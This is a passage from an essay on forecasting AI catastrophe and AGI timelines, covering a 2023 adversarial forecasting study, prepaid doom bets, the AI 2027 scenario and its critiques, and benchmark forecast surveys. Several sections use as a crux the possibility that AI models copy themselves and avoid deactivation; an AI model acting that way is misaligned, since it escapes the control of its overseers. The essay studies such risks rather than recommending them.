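Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which coincided with the study. Only one mentioned anything like a new argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, all by tiny amounts.

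Misunderstanding does not explain the result well. In a closing survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group described its opponents' arguments much as the opponents did. Some still complained that the other side had missed the point, and summarising an argument is easier than appreciating its strength. Even so, Alexander's explanation looks much weaker after the 80 hours than it did after the tournament.

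Adversarial collaborations elsewhere in science have done somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars often had a new joint experiment to argue over, while participants in the AI debate had only each other's reasons, because the events that might have tested their forecasts were years away.

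### What a crux is worth

People often say that some event "would change my mind" without saying how likely the event is or how far they would move, so the institute asked participants for both numbers. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The institute collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and forecasts of about an hour each on four questions. For each event, participants gave the chance that it would happen and their probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it did not.

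Rosenberg and colleagues use these numbers to calculate a "value of information", which is how much learning the answer should reduce a person's uncertainty. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question can be measured in bits, the unit Christiano used for credit. At probability *p*, the uncertainty is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is one bit at 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%.

In their example, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. If it does not, she must lower it to 15.7%, because the two figures, weighted by their chances, have to average 20%. The value of the crux to her is then:

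- uncertainty now, at 20%: 0.722 bits
- average uncertainty afterwards: 0.35 × 0.855 + 0.65 × 0.627 = 0.707 bits
- value of the crux: 0.015 bits, or about 2% of her uncertainty

Alice thinks the event she named is quite likely, and learning whether it happens would move her forecast by several points either way. Yet the answer would be worth only a fiftieth as much to her as learning whether the catastrophe happens. The leading questions were about as good for the concerned group. Across participants' own best questions, the median value was 5% of the maximum for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

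The low values are partly a matter of logic, because anyone who is nearly certain must expect to stay that way. A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, since a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

### The best question, and how little it settles

A second measure, the "value of discrimination", is how much two people's disagreement should shrink once they know the answer to a question. The highest-scoring question on this measure was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The researchers illustrate it with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, who represent the median pair of opponents.

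| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR reaches that conclusion | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that METR reaches it | 15% | 31.5% | |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the METR finding is, so Rosenberg and colleagues combine their estimates using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22%. Weighting the gaps that would remain with and without the finding by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, a reduction of 5.35%. That percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement, which they seem to have applied directly to the original 22.7-point gap. On either calculation, the best question found would be expected to narrow the gap by about one point.

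Even that small convergence depends on whose probability for the finding is right. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because her present forecast is already the average of her two possible later ones. The gap falls to 20.9 points if Blake's 15% is right. Almost all of the narrowing comes from the chance that Yael has overestimated the probability of the finding and becomes less worried when it doesn't appear. Blake's forecast would hardly change whether or not it appears.

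Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) would halve their estimates. The alignment researchers' opinions would not change the median sceptic's forecast, so learning the answer to this second question would on average widen the gap between the groups.

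This is partly reasonable, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that new evidence has appeared. But it gives the other side nothing to examine. If two people each believe only their own experts, they have learned why they disagree but not how to resolve it.

Six questions, some on popular topics, had no value as cruxes to the median member of either group. They included whether US growth would average 4% up to 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. The participants also forecast the probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. Ten of the 22 said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some of the eight argued that an AI useful enough to produce such growth would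 have to be under control. MacAskill and Moll's bet on 15% growth could therefore settle a large economic disagreement and leave people just as divided about the danger.

### Where the two groups part

Both groups expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics' median forecast was a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group's was 88%. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

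They disagreed mostly about what would happen between the arrival of capable AI and those outcomes. When the institute asked in what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and a fair chance that society would choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. Concerned participants thought that human-level AI would quickly speed up AI research, and that a system could act through people and computers without robots.

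This arose from a disagreement about which outcome needs explaining. Sceptics said that extinction is unlikely because it requires many things to go wrong, while concerned participants said that survival requires many things to go right. Both sides accepted deBoer's principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. A question that resolves in 2030 does little to settle that disagreement, which is probably why the search for short-term cruxes found so little.

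### What has happened since

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the tournament's short-term questions overall, but their accuracy differed on the questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models reached on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters | Credit to experts |
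|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.1 bits |

The same rapid improvement in language models caused all three results, so they are closer to one win than to three. The experts had also expected an AI to win gold at the mathematics olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035, both much later than it happened.

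This record should make people somewhat less willing to defer to superforecasters about the speed of AI progress. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the two sides in the 2023 study already agreed that very capable AI was likely by 2100. They disagreed about how dangerous it would be and how soon, and no benchmark tests how dangerous it would be.

The institute now surveys a larger panel regularly, in surveys including the 2026 question about AGI. It does not seem to have asked the original 22 participants for new forecasts. The METR question runs to the end of 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues plan to compare the two sides' short-term forecasts then, but say they do not know how much accuracy on 2030 should count when judging forecasts for 2100.

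### Do these probabilities rest on anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, think that numbers like these should not guide policy. They argue that a probability needs support either from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to count, or from a theory that has passed tests. An insurer can use the records of millions of past drivers, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. Someone who gives a 20% chance of extinction from AI has neither kind of support, so on this argument the figure only expresses a feeling as a number.

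The 2023 study supports this objection well, because the concerned participants' estimates changed direction in a way that an insurer's would not. One question asked how likely a later catastrophe would be if, by 2030, AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. Their median answer was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. The deaths were a reason for more alarm in the ten-minute version but were mildly reassuring in the longer one, presumably because some participants expected governments to react.

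One reply is that reference classes do exist, but it is hard to choose among them. Concerned participants pointed to the arrival of humans, after which large mammals died out on most continents. Sceptics pointed to earlier alarms about technology, such as the millennium bug. Neither comparison is close, but one concerned participant sensibly concluded that the conflict between them should at least make people doubt very confident starting points. The objection therefore counts as heavily against a forecast of 0.0000001% as against one of 65%.

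Others reply that governments have to decide something about AI even without a sound probability. A minister who declines to name a number and then does nothing has still acted as though the risk were low. This is true, but it does not make the available numbers any better. If spending on safety were proportional to the risk, a government using the concerned group's final median would spend about 170 times as much as one using the sceptics' median. One sceptic said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same response, since both were far too high. Many people who cannot agree on a probability could agree on that, although the median sceptic's figure for existential catastrophe was well below 1%.

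CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, accepts much of the objection and proposes a different kind of estimate. It argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes much more from ignorance than from chance. Suppose you have seen a star on one side of a die, and three other sides might have stars too. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but could be as high as four in six. CSET would report both figures, calling the first belief and the second plausibility. This is more honest than a single number, but the range for AI extinction would probably be wide enough to include the forecasts of both groups in the study.

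Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat a median from a forecasting exercise as a measurement, least of all in a cost-benefit calculation. Their argument is weaker against the smaller claims inside the forecasts. Yael's 31.5% for the METR finding has a resolution date and a named judge, and the finding would test part of the theory she relies on. If she and people like her turn out to be badly wrong about such events, that is a reason to trust their forecast of catastrophe less.

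### Paying the pessimist first

Tabarrok and Caplan would tell anyone who states a probability to bet on it. But a pessimist who makes an ordinary bet on human extinction can only lose money, because if she is right, no one will be left to pay or collect.

Caplan (2017) published a bet with Yudkowsky that avoids this problem. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start, so Yudkowsky can spend the money before the world ends if he is right. Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth on that date.

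Let *p* be the chance that the world ends this way. Yudkowsky receives $100 and expects to repay 200(1 − *p*) dollars, so ignoring interest, he breaks even when *p* is 50%. But at 2% real interest (interest above inflation), $200 paid thirteen years later is worth 200 / 1.02¹³, or about $155, at the start. He then breaks even when 155(1 − *p*) = 100, so *p* is about 35%.

| Real interest rate | Value in 2017 of $200 in 2030 | Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of the end is | Caplan, if sure the world survives, breaks even if the chance of repayment is |
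|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | $155 | 35% | 65% |
| 4% | $120 | 17% | 83% |
| 5.5% | $100 | 0% | 100% |

At a real interest rate of 5.5%, someone sure the world would survive could take Yudkowsky's side without losing money. Caplan noticed this and described the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at 2% above inflation, he would owe about $129 in 2030 and nothing if the world had ended. That is better for him than owing Caplan $200, whatever he thinks of the risk. The bet is a good deal only for a pessimist who cannot borrow at less than 5.5% above inflation, so accepting it shows a need for cash as well as a fear of AI.

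It also depends on trust. Another reader thought the most important question was whether both men or their heirs would remember to settle. The terms make Yudkowsky's heirs responsible if they inherit more than $200 from him. Caplan is in effect lending money for thirteen years, without security, to a man who may see little reason to save for 2030. At 2% interest, if Caplan saw only an 80% chance of being repaid should the world survive, he would need the risk of the world ending to be below 19% to come out ahead.

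Yudkowsky warned readers not to take the bet as a considered forecast. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, on a Go match and on the US election, while Caplan kept winning his own bets. So he asked Caplan to bet with him on the end of the world, joking that Caplan's winning streak might prevent it.

Caplan has since repeated the bet with Greg Colbourn. He explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Colbourn $250 in exchange for an inflation-adjusted $500, due on the same date as in the first bet. The shorter period means a higher annual interest rate, since doubling the money takes 5.5% over thirteen years but about 10% over seven.

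Colbourn also accepted a larger prepaid bet, which runs to the end of 2027 and is described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. This bet made the problems of credit and trust explicit. One reader asked whether Colbourn could get a cheaper loan, and the answer was that he could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest that might rise. Another objected that he would have to lock up twice the sum he received, plus extra collateral, so that PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, could have money now. That reader thought he would do better to give PauseAI his own savings. Collateral protects the optimist, but a pessimist who sets aside enough money to guarantee repayment gains no extra money to spend before the catastrophe he expects.

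One of Yudkowsky's earlier bets came closer to what he believes. A reader of Caplan's post said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and would get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created a superintelligent AI that did not share human aims and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of that outcome is 1%. Because he owes nothing until such an AI exists, the bet tests his central claim, that it would kill everyone, and not when it will arrive. But the reader mentioned no deadline, so the bet may never be settled.

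For most people who disagree about extinction, an ordinary bet on a crux would be more practical. In the 2023 study, the median concerned participant gave the METR finding a 25% chance and the median sceptic gave it 1%. If the concerned participant staked $10 against the sceptic's $90, she would expect to gain $15 and the sceptic $9, and the winner could spend the money in 2031. But if METR found nothing, the median concerned participant would still put the chance of catastrophe at about 23%.

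## AI 2027: a forecast published with its model

The two groups in the 2023 study disagreed about what would happen between the arrival of very capable AI and a possible disaster. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of those years in detail. In its scenario, clumsy AI assistants go on sale in mid-2025. A fictional company called OpenBrain then builds systems that speed up its own research, and during 2027 it moves from fully automated coding to superintelligence. The scenario has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which the race continues. Kokotajlo and colleagues also published the research behind the dates and offered prizes for the best rival scenarios.

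Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. His reputation as a forecaster comes largely from a 2021 blog post on what AI would look like by 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that he had got nearly everything right. The exceptions it listed included US restrictions on chip exports to China, which he predicted for mid-2024 but which came in late 2022, and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy, which happened three years before he expected. This was a friendly assessment, since Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped to write the scenario.

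### One story and a spread of dates

A detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. Eli Lifland, a forecaster and another co-author, accepted this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He still thought the details were worth working through because doing so produces specific hypotheses.

The year in the title also caused confusion. The forecasters thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total passes 50%.

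In November 2025, Marcus seized on Kokotajlo's acknowledgement that he now expected AGI later. Marcus had already called the scenario a work of fiction, and in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* he concluded that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". The authors then added a note to their website about the most likely year and the medians. In a reply to *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, an outside check of the scenario, a team member gave the authors' medians as roughly 2028 to 2033. They had not hidden the difference, since Alexander's introduction had carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Still, they could have expected readers to take the year in the title as the forecast.

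Marcus's reply dealt mainly with the date, although the scenario offers much more to argue about. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 gave critics less to work with. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but put the chance of it coming true at about 6% and said it would have been better if Anthropic had also predicted some intermediate steps. To argue with the date, the paper first had to define it more precisely and work out what the years before it would need to look like.

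### Turning a time horizon into a date

One method in the scenario's timelines model starts from METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that this is not how long a system can work unattended.

The method has four steps:

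1. Take the horizon of the best current system, at an 80% success rate.
2. Decide how long the horizon would have to be for AI to replace human programmers.
3. Count how many times the first figure must double to reach the second.
4. Estimate how long each doubling will take, and add up the times.

METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), made a simpler forecast. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. METR warned that the trend might change and that its tasks might not represent ordinary work. *The Customer Is the Builder* uses the same technique, but redraws the line 10,000 times with different selections of models to see how much the dates vary. That variation understates the uncertainty, because every line assumes that the trend continues and that METR's tasks are a fair sample.

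AI 2027 had to specify what horizon would be enough to replace programmers, which METR's paper did not. It also allowed for doublings getting quicker, on the reasoning that an AI able to do any task a person can, however long, would have an unlimited horizon. If such an AI ever arrives, the curve must bend upwards at some point. This is a reasonable argument for an eventual bend, but it does not show that the bend had begun by 2025 or how sharp it would be.

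### The critique by titotal

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model, focused mainly on the bending curve. In that version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, any number of doublings takes at most 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value.

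The table applies this to three starting points. The target is an 80% horizon of one working year (2,000 hours), and the first doubling takes 4.5 months in every case.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months, if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months, if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13.0 | 58 | 34 |
| 1 minute | 16.9 | 76 | 37 |
| 1 second | 22.8 | 103 | 41 |

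The first row is roughly where AI stood in the spring of 2025. There, the choice of curve moves the date by two years. With a bending curve, a system that could manage only one-second tasks would reach the target seven months later than one that could manage 15-minute tasks. The date therefore depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the measured horizon.

titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly, and that a graph the authors had circulated did not match their model. The authors conceded the error in the graph, which AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) still labels as erroneous, but they went on defending a curve that bends. More than a year later they came much closer to titotal's main complaint. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, listed "huge weaknesses" in relying on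 time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon would be long enough to replace programmers, or whether any finite one would, and people disagree strongly about the bend, which can change the forecast enormously.

From the start, Lifland suspected that the model contained mistakes nobody had found, so his median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's December 2028. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate and that he was glad he had made the adjustment.

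AI 2027 published its assumptions, so titotal could dispute particular ones. A critic could change one input, leave the rest alone and see how far the forecast date moved. DeBoer and Alexander had only a deadline to discuss. Someone can accept titotal's whole critique and still expect AI to replace programmers by 2030 for other reasons.

Publishing a model does not guarantee that the dispute will be settled soon. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, the two curves in the table reach about 95 and 115 minutes after one year, a gap that could easily be noise. After two years they reach 10 hours and 38 hours, but by then METR would have trouble measuring the difference because its tasks are too short to test the longest horizons reliably. So the two sides had found something close to a crux, but evidence could test it only during a short period.

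A detailed model can also make a guess look better supported than it is. One reader on LessWrong, discussing *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, recalled an earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of how much computing AGI would need. Cotra predicted spending and hardware prices well, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%. That one parameter, which she had said she was least certain about, ruined the result.

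### The later models and the moving medians

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with a new one, the AI Futures Model, and began publishing regular revisions. Its main milestone is now the automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows which inputs moved the date. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one.

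On a constant trend, a system that starts at one hour would have taken 69 months to reach the old target at the old speed, and would take 44 months to reach the new target at the new speed. Kokotajlo's median moved less, from late 2029 to mid-2028, presumably because the full model already allowed for progress to speed up. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The change in speed came from METR's new measurements, but the target was shortened because a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed Kokotajlo. A critic could therefore accept the new speed and still reject the new target.

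In August the team added two alternatives to time horizons: company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, thought the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On those estimates the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

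This calculation is easier to criticise than the earlier one. Kokotajlo drew partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who he suspects overestimate how much AI helps them. A reader also objected that no speed-up, however large, proves that AI can work without human programmers. The model relies on a guess to get from speeding up a team to replacing it.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. But the AI Futures Project admits that its members' existing views may have subconsciously biased their choice of inputs, and that Lifland had seen the results of a simplified version before choosing some of his. Because the same people chose all the numbers, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three methods were independent.

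### Who grades the scenario, and how

In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, they estimated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 50% means half as fast. Their overall figure was about 65%. In July they thought 75% was closer, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so the authors averaged within each category first to keep these from dominating. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The table shows how each figure affects the scenario's central event, the move from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes all of 2027 in the story.

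| Pace compared with the scenario | Begins | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Summer 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 84% | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

These dates are counted forward from April 2025. AI 2027 expected spending on computing and staff to grow more slowly in later years, and adjusting for this moved the 65% range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Several of the grades depend on the comparison used. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 104% of the speed in a central run of the 2025 model, but at only 66% of the speed shown on the faulty graph. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

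The worst grade, 17%, was for uplift, or how much AI was helping researchers. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, a co-author said the score mostly reflected a change of mind about the starting point. They had overestimated uplift in early 2025, before METR published its trial with programmers. By the end of the year, uplift had risen to about where they had first thought it started.

Even a benchmark score can be disputed. AI 2027 forecast that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The forecasters counted the best result as 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1. *Checking in on AI-2027*, by an outside reader, gives the same model's score as 80% and calls the forecast remarkably close. Companies sometimes publish a second, higher score from runs that use more computing, which may explain the difference.

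The August range isn't directly comparable with the February figure because the authors removed the old benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They had good reason to drop outdated items, but some of the apparent acceleration may come from the change of method.

For the predictions without numbers, the authors quoted passages from the scenario and commented on each in a sentence or two, such as "This seems correct". They concluded that most were on pace. This is the weakest part of the exercise, because they had no set standard for a correct prediction and nobody else judged the predictions. They recorded some misses, including a race between US companies that was closer than they had predicted. They also conceded that a passage about training AI to follow written rules was already true when they published it, which made it an easy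 prediction.

Readers found other problems. One asked how the authors could approve passages about Agent-1, OpenBrain's advanced internal model, when their own graph gave Agent-1 a horizon that no real system had reached. Another challenged the verdict that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was on track. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards, and the studies behind the companies' decisions mostly tested whether AI helped novices. A third pointed out that companies release their best coding systems within about a month, whereas the story suggested a much longer delay. The authors replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that they agreed with this last point and had forgotten to mention it.

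A prediction market means the authors don't grade their own forecast, but it doesn't make vague predictions more precise. In a March 2026 copy of Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, traders gave a 62% chance that the "mainstream narrative" about AI would have shifted, which somebody will have to judge. They also gave a 28% chance that a public model had used 10²⁷ calculations in training by the end of 2025. That deadline had already passed, but companies rarely disclose such figures, so traders could still have been uncertain whether it had been met.

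### How well forecasters predicted the benchmarks

AI 2027 chose which of its own predictions to grade. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of 421 people that fixed its questions in advance. They predicted what AI would score on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, along with company revenue, public concern and OpenAI's ratings of danger. The survey's organisers recruited most of them through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people, so they were unusually bullish.

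Many respondents also gave an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If the group is well calibrated, about 80% of these intervals should contain the answer.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
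| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The medians were very close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. This is a good result for a year in which scores more than doubled on three of the five. It was partly due to timing, because OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open, and forecasts made before that were much too low.

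A forecast of a test score can miss because the test is flawed, which may have happened with SWE-bench. Forecasters expected scores to approach 90%, and Epoch AI's reviewer was puzzled that they had not. OpenAI has since said that the benchmark contains faulty tests, so the highest achievable score may have been lower than forecasters thought.

Forecasters did worse on questions about AI's effects outside the tests. Revenue was nearly double the median forecast, and only 58% of the forecasters' intervals contained it. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI found that most forecasts would still have been too low with the correct figure. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical and biological danger from medium to high, which it did.

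The AI 2027 authors' benchmark forecasts are a poor way to tell whether their dates are right. Lifland's median timeline has been around 2031, while that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has been several decades. According to Epoch AI, a crucial part of the difference is how well they think benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. Erdil can expect scores to rise quickly and still think that most of the work towards AGI will remain. He and Lifland could easily take the same side of a bet on next year's scores.

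In the survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every job by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference could be due to chance. Accurate benchmark forecasts for one year therefore give no reason to prefer either group's view of the 2030s.

A different group, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, did much worse at the same kind of question. In 2026 the institute judged from recent benchmark scores that the panel's median expert was expecting far too little progress. The survey's respondents had volunteered through channels that mostly reach people who follow AI closely, so they may have known the recent trends better than the panel did.

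### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Cotra came third in the survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reported that her forecasts had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too low on revenue, and she made new predictions for the end of 2026. She now works at METR, and her median forecast for METR's longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours. By early March, she already considered that too low.

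Cotra also chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing each harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that she checked them in August with help from two AI models.

| Field | Easier task | August 2026 | Harder task | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Finish a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player of Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
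| Organising | A child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | A wedding for 100 | Far from done |
| Video | A mostly coherent four-minute film | Close | A film over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Designing games | A simple two-hour story game | Probably done | A high-quality game, such as a ten-hour adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Unclear |

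Several AI systems scored a perfect 42 at the 2026 olympiad, a year after all of them had failed on problem 6. The forecast about a journal paper is harder to judge. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people told Cotra that it could not yet explain its research well enough to write the paper. She thought her forecast had been beaten "in spirit", though someone who had bet on its exact wording might have disagreed.

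Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these tasks 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but that is only a rough impression. Her probabilities imply about five successes out of ten by December, and there were three or four by mid-August, a little over 60% of the way through the year. But AI had clearly progressed faster than she expected in mathematics, though not in organising.

She had also given a 10% chance that AI would come close to fully automating AI research by the end of 2026, and she did not think the August results should automatically raise that estimate. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. This bias affects almost any forecast that someone can score, including forecasts of the seven events in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet.

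### The November revision

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that progress was about twice as fast as in earlier years and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

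Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's own model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A superhuman AI researcher is a system so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

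To get new dates, Lifland and colleagues discarded the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining futures gave a median of February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But the model had given METR's estimate less than a 4% chance, so it may be wrong in ways that also affect the remaining futures. Lifland and colleagues considered this and could not say with confidence where the model had gone wrong.

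The observation is uncertain too. METR said a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it. If the true figure were 1.3, AI's share would be a factor of only about 1.2, and the authors' August forecasts would need much less revision. Outsiders cannot easily check the figure, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying that publishing it would help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports a sceptic's complaints about this, and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

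In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many people were making up for not reacting earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been open about their internal pace.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used other companies' data to reach the opposite conclusion. He cited figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in real work, where tasks are messier than those in METR's tests. By his account, the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete internally at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than either the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend implies. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not released comparable detail.

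Naam and AI 2027 therefore disagree about the present as well as the future, and they are looking at different companies. It would help if Anthropic published the kind of figures on real work that OpenAI has. If Anthropic's staff were handing over much longer tasks than OpenAI's, Naam would have a reason to reconsider. Otherwise, the forecasters would.

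## Measuring what AI does now: a trial with developers and a study of research agents

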